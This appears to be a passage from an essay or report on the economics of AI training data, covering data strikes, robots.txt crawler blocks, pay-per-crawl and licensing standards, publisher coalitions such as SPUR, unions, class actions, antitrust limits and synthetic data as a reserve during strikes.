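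Renewals will provide better evidence. Suppose a developer has licensed an archive for training at $10 million a year, and the highest court then rules that such training is lawful without a licence. If the developer renews the same rights at nearly the same price, it must need something it cannot get by copying what is already public. If it offers $100,000, most of the old price was probably for legal safety. The archive might still be valuable for training, because the developer would have little reason to pay for material it could now use for free.

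## What groups can do by withdrawing, redirecting or pooling data

A single contributor who refuses a poor offer puts little pressure on a developer. A group can do more by withdrawing its data, giving it to a rival, or pooling it and negotiating together.

### Data strikes before chatbots

The first estimates of what a data strike could achieve concern film recommendations. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) took a million ratings by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens, deleted the ratings of randomly chosen strikers, and retrained a recommender system on the rest. The strikers kept using the system, but without their ratings it could only show them films in order of average rating.

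With everyone's data, the recommendation system picked out 77.4% of the films that people had rated highly. A strike by 30% of users lowered this to 76.7%. Ranking films by average rating alone was only 1.4 percentage points worse than personal recommendations, so the strike removed half the benefit of personalisation. If the same 30% stopped using the service altogether, the figure fell to 53.9%, mostly because the company lost their business as well as their data. Either protest would be hard to organise, since 30% of Netflix's subscribers is about 55 million people, according to Quartz.

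A 30% strike removed 50.2% of the benefit on the small dataset and 37.0% on one 20 times as large, where most of the loss fell on the strikers. Other users' loss dropped from 25.4% of their benefit to 4.2%, probably because the remaining ratings in the large dataset already covered most tastes. The loss to other users is the better guide to how a strike would affect a language model, because a recommender needs a person's own ratings to serve that person well, whereas a chatbot can answer a blogger's questions without being trained on the blog.

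Strikes by people with something in common affected similar users more than others. When half of the women on MovieLens went on strike, recommendations worsened by 0.38% for the other women and by 0.09% for everyone else. A strike by half of the horror fans worsened recommendations about seven times as much for the remaining horror fans as for other users. A specialised group may therefore be able to make a model worse in its own field even if the model's overall performance hardly drops.

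### Language models trained without the sites that refuse

Websites can refuse AI companies through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers (programs that copy web pages) which pages they may fetch. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what a developer loses by obeying. They took FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of educational web pages, and removed documents from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut 8% of the tokens. In another version, they also removed documents from 1,158 news publishers, which cut about 4% more. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version.

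| Score (%) | All sites | Without blocked sites | Without blocked sites or news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Academic knowledge in many subjects | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| Questions about New York Times articles | 28.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 |

The models' general knowledge did not suffer, even when the training data excluded news publishers' sites. Fan and colleagues think that republished articles and other sources filled the gaps. After they removed the blocked sites, documents that shared a long passage with a New York Times article were still three-quarters as common as before. A newspaper that blocks crawlers from its own site cannot block them from every site that has copied its stories.

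In narrower tests, the model trained without blocked sites was worse at facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and at spotting deliberately falsified statements. The clearest gap was in medicine. The researchers trained a model that had already learned from 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text on 100 billion more, with or without the blocked medical sites. Including those sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on public-health and science facts from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a shorter version of the experiment, the gain on biomedical research did not appear. Medical publishers may still have a better case for payment than newspapers do, at least when a developer wants text for training.

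The experiment may understate what a leading developer would lose. Other pages replaced the blocked ones, so each model still got its full 100 billion tokens. A model this small also cannot store many rare facts. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of obscure facts, gives some idea of how many could be at stake. While filtering an earlier set of questions, it dropped those whose reference pages belonged to publishers that had restricted AI companies' use of their sites, which cut the set by 30.4%, from 2,664 questions to 1,855. Some of the answers surely exist elsewhere, but many obscure facts appear on very few sites.

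### What a crawler block achieves

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler by September 2025. The share was 25.2% among the top thousand sites, 55.4% among news outlets rated high for factual accuracy, and 3.7% among those rated low.

These blocks came too late for much of the web. OpenAI started letting sites refuse its crawler in August 2023, after it had trained GPT-4. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, in a sample of popular sites, over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that now block Common Crawl from the same pages. Copies of the corpus that people have already downloaded still contain that text.

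A developer can delete old copies voluntarily. *Apertus* (2025) describes how Swiss public institutions building an open model checked websites' rules for crawlers in January 2025 and removed blocked pages from all their web data, going back to 2013. Regulators can sometimes force a deletion. Vincent and colleagues cite a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. But such an order requires a breach of the law, so a publisher that has merely changed its mind about crawlers cannot count on getting one.

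Blocks are more useful for protecting new pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed robots.txt. But compliance is voluntary, and *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reports that it varies with the type of crawler.

Blocking AI crawlers can also reduce a publisher's own traffic. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, compared publishers that blocked the crawlers with publishers that had not yet blocked them or never did. About 75% of the top publishers had blocked them at some point from mid-2023 onwards. Visits to the publishers that blocked fell by about 7% within six weeks. A panel of human readers showed a similar but less certain fall, so the drop was probably not just in visits by bots. Zhao and Berman suspect that people visit a newspaper less when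 chatbots stop mentioning it. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024.

Suppose a newspaper earns $10 million a year from visitors and loses 7% of that by blocking. If the block has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a licence, it pays only if the licence is worth more than $7 million a year. Blocking might therefore make sense for a national newspaper, but hardly for a local one. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde later let in OpenAI, which had paid for a licence, while blocking other developers.

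A small site may be unable to opt out of AI training without losing readers who find it through search. According to *terms.txt* (2026), more than a third of the crawler requests in one classification came from bots that serve several purposes, so a rule meant to stop training can also remove a site from search results.

### Charging for each visit

Site owners can use robots.txt to refuse crawlers, but not to set a price for access. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began testing a scheme called pay-per-crawl in July 2025. The site's owner sets a fee, and a crawler that has not agreed to pay it receives a "payment required" message instead of the page. Because Cloudflare's servers withhold the page, the scheme does not depend on crawler operators choosing to comply. Site owners still cannot use it to charge for pages that a developer already has.

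Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard for publishing licence terms in a form that crawlers can read. Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and others backed it at its launch in September 2025. A site can ask for a fee per crawl or per use of its work in an AI system's answer. The RSL Collective, a related non-profit, offers to negotiate for many sites together, much as ASCAP does for songwriters. At launch, no leading developer had agreed to pay through it.

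Whether a publisher charges per crawl or per use can matter more than the rate. Suppose a chatbot's crawler fetches an article once for 1 cent, and the developer stores a copy and uses it in 10,000 answers. A fee per crawl earns the publisher 1 cent, while a fee of a tenth of a cent per answer earns $10. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion* that David Buttle, who helps run a coalition of news publishers, argues for payment by use for this reason. But only the developer knows how often it uses a stored copy, so publishers would need its cooperation or a right to audit its records.

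### People who stop posting

Some people withdraw their data without intending to put pressure on anyone. Many programmers now ask a chatbot the questions they used to post on Stack Overflow, where the answers were public and AI developers could train on them. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that posting on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Burtch and colleagues, whose work Zhao and Berman cite, also found a decline at Stack Overflow but none in Reddit communities on the same subjects, perhaps because people go to Reddit for company as well as answers.

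This decline gives the former posters no bargaining power, because they have made no demand that a developer could meet. It may strengthen the largest developers. A programmer who describes a new bug to ChatGPT instead of posting about it gives the information to OpenAI and withholds it from everyone else, including OpenAI's smaller rivals. The loss to the public is smaller if chatbots take over only the easy questions. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites a theoretical model in which chatbots take over only those questions and the overall quality of contributions can rise.

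### Giving data to a rival

A group can also use its data to strengthen a competitor. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*, simulated users contributing data to a small company for film ratings, Pinterest recommendations, image recognition and the detection of abusive comments. They measured how much the contributions closed the gap between a poor baseline and the performance of a large company with everyone's data. Contributions from 10% of users closed 80% of the gap for Pinterest, and contributions from 20% did so for the other three tasks. Closing 90% of the gap took between 20% and 40%.

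Strikes had much less effect. When 30% of users gave their data to the rival and also deleted it from the large company, the deletion narrowed the gap by at most 5 more percentage points.

These were small models, but the 2022 scaling law gives almost the same result for language. Suppose the large developer has 10 trillion tokens, its rival has 100 billion, and contributors raise the rival's total to 2 trillion. The rival's loss then falls by 0.17, which closes 79% of the gap if the two models are the same size. Withdrawing 2 trillion tokens from the large developer would raise its loss by only about 0.005, less than one-thirtieth of the rival's improvement.

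The remaining 21% may be what customers pay for, and the rival still has to afford the training. Contributors also need to be able to move their data. Google lets users export theirs, and European law gives people a right to take personal data from one company to another, but comments scattered across other people's websites are hard to collect.

Public and community projects show what such a rival might look like. The Swiss developers of Apertus released their model for anyone to use. In 2025, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and its partners published the Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed and public-domain text. They used it to train 7-billion-parameter models that performed roughly as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. Both projects relied mainly on text that was already public, so neither needed large numbers of people to contribute data. Large companies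 can also use what both projects released, so contributing to them does not clearly give contributors an advantage over those companies.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, kept more control over its data. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading aloud, collected about 300 hours of speech, and built its own speech recognition system for the language. It lets others use the data only on terms meant to benefit Māori people. Few other recordings existed, so a company that wanted a similar system had a good reason to accept those terms.

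### The case for collective bargaining

In June 2025, Vincent, Prewitt and Li argued for pooling data. They say AI makes it easier to extract value from public information, which widens the gap between what the information is worth to society and what its producers earn. They predict that producers will respond by keeping more of it secret or producing less, and that those with the most capital will gain most from whatever stays public, because they can best afford to act on it.

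The intermediaries that Vincent and colleagues recommend would share information with some parties, rather than lock it away or give it to everyone. They think that regulation would adapt too slowly and that AI companies have the political power to weaken it. Open models would not solve the problem either if profiting from them still requires a great deal of money. Developers could also benefit from intermediaries, because contributors who share in the proceeds have a reason to supply honest, well-documented data.

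The paper argues from incentives and does not measure how much more a pool would earn. It also concedes that pools could become harmful cartels. Its most practical suggestion may be to organise around data that nobody has collected yet, such as recordings from brain implants or detailed health tracking. A pool that forms before the data exists can withhold all of it, whereas authors and publishers are trying to organise after developers have copied much of their work.

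### The SPUR coalition

News publishers are better organised than most other data contributors. The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries (The Straits Times, 2026, *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use*). The Daily Mail's owner joined its board in November (Owen, 2026, *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*).

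Founding members pay the highest fees and sit on the board, while small publishers can join for a nominal sum. Some small titles belong through trade bodies. *AI doesn't adhere to borders* (Granger, 2026) describes one such body, a network of 120 independent and community publishers that gives its members a voice in discussions with AI companies. A local news site could not get into those discussions by itself.

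But SPUR does not sell its members' work. SPUR's *Frequently asked questions* describe it as "not a collective licensing organisation" and leave members free to make their own deals, so it has no joint payment to share out and no joint supply to withhold. A Guardian executive told a conference in June that collective licensing would "minimise the outcome". Publishers whose work is hard to replace can do better alone, as the theory of joint selling predicts. The smaller members have more to gain from a single seller, but they do not control the board.

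SPUR's main achievement so far is a technical standard under which AI companies would record when they retrieve news content, cite it, or use it as evidence (Granger, 2026, *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*). If developers agreed to it, publishers would know much more about what their work is worth in chatbots' answers. They would learn little about its value in pretraining, because a trained model does not look up the articles it learned from.

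Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, doubted in June that the publisher coalition SPUR could help his newspaper, which already had deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, and he thought collective action could make a company slower and weaker. Other publishers combine individual deals with collective action. The New York Times, which was already licensing its work to Amazon and suing OpenAI, joined SPUR in October. OpenAI has signed about 20 deals with publishers and faces a similar number of lawsuits, including several that publishers filed jointly, according to Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*.

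### Unions, trusts and class actions

Unions have a stronger threat than publishers' coalitions because they can withhold work as well as data. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023. The resulting contract barred studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating AI output as a writer's work. It left open whether studios could train AI on scripts, though the union reserved the right to argue that they could not. The strike hurt the studios directly, so it won writers control over how studios used AI in writers' jobs, but it did not win them payment from the developers that had trained AI on their scripts.

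A data trust is a body whose trustees must manage people's data in those people's interests. It suits hospital patients or users of fitness trackers, who can't strike because they don't supply their data as employees. A trust can refuse a buyer or set conditions, but its power depends on whether the buyer can get similar data elsewhere.

The largest payment to a pooled group came from a class action, the $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement, in which a few authors sued on behalf of everyone in a similar position. A class action of this kind covers all eligible people unless they opt out, whereas a union or a trust has to recruit its members one at a time. But a class action requires a legal wrong that the members share, and it ends with a single payment.

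### Free riding and competition law

Voluntary groups have trouble recruiting because outsiders can get the benefits without contributing. If AI companies adopt SPUR's standard, publishers that never paid a fee may get better records too. The problem is worse for crawler blocks, since a site that stays open can pick up the mentions and readers that a rival gives up by blocking. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* cites a study that found a small but growing number of popular sites explicitly inviting AI crawlers.

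A group that recruits enough members may break competition law. Employees can usually bargain together legally, but freelance writers and publishers count as businesses, and businesses that jointly set a price or refuse to sell may be forming an illegal cartel. Even shared contract terms can create legal risk. Katz (2014) discussed an association of scientific publishers that recommended its own model licences to members, who would otherwise compete over how open their terms were. He pointed out that competitors who claim that acting together serves the public generally face suspicion under antitrust law. SPUR's decision to leave prices to its members probably reduces its antitrust risk.

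Vincent and colleagues want safe harbours from governments, and they also suggest that individual American states might be able to shield joint bargaining from federal antitrust law. An exemption may come with conditions. ASCAP and BMI can license songwriters' work collectively under settlements with the US government, but they must license anyone who asks, and a court sets the fee if the parties disagree. A writers' body under the same rules could collect money from every developer but couldn't refuse to license its members' work.

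Governments can also require buyers of data to negotiate. After Canada passed a law requiring large platforms to bargain with news organisations, Google agreed in 2023 to pay them C$100 million a year, which a collective distributes among them. Meta instead removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. The law covered news on platforms, not AI training, but an AI developer required to negotiate over data could likewise decide to do without it.

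### The conflict with open knowledge

Groups gain power by restricting access, but this also hurts people outside the dispute. *terms.txt* points out that robots.txt cannot distinguish commercial training from archiving or research that uses the same crawler, so publishers who block one often block the other. Blocking also hurts public alternatives to commercial models. Apertus, for example, excluded every page whose owner had objected by January 2025, while a company that keeps its old copies loses none of those pages. Blocking may therefore widen the lead of the developers it targets.

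Blocking may also make free corpora less reliable. *When Search Eats the Web* models a web in which the best publishers leave first and the remaining text gets worse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that sources rated highly for accuracy fell from 0.46% to 0.26% of the tokens in FineWeb, a general web corpus, between its 2020 and 2025 releases. Blocking may not explain the whole decline, because the mix of pages on the web also changed. Their measure of educational quality improved over a similar period, so the damage seems to be concentrated in news and politics.

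Wikipedia's editors and open-source developers face this conflict most directly, because they chose to let everyone use their work. Vincent and colleagues suggest a licence that keeps such work free for everyone except the largest companies in the market. It would apply only to new versions, since people who have already received the work under an open licence can keep using it. Some contributors would reject this licence on principle, because they do not consider knowledge open if its owners choose who may use it.

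### Synthetic data as a reserve during a strike

A developer that expects a data strike can prepare for it, much as the British government stockpiled coal before the miners' strike of 1984. The developer can generate rewrites of the text it already has and train on those while the data strike lasts.

Suppose a strike costs a coalition of publishers $3 million a month in lost readers and fees, and they can afford six months of it. If the developer has no substitute for their text and loses $10 million a month, it would lose $60 million over the strike, so it has good reason to settle early. If archived and synthetic text cut its losses to $1 million a month, waiting out the strike would cost it only $6 million, and it would reject any higher demand. The publishers' text may be as valuable as ever in the long run, but they would run out of money before the developer needed it.

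The reserve does not cover events that happen after the strike begins, so publishers who supply current news for retrieval can put pressure on a developer much faster than those who supply text for pretraining. Publishers can also limit the reserve in advance with a licence that forbids the developer to rewrite their articles, or requires it to delete the rewrites when the licence ends. They have to get that clause before they hand over the archive.
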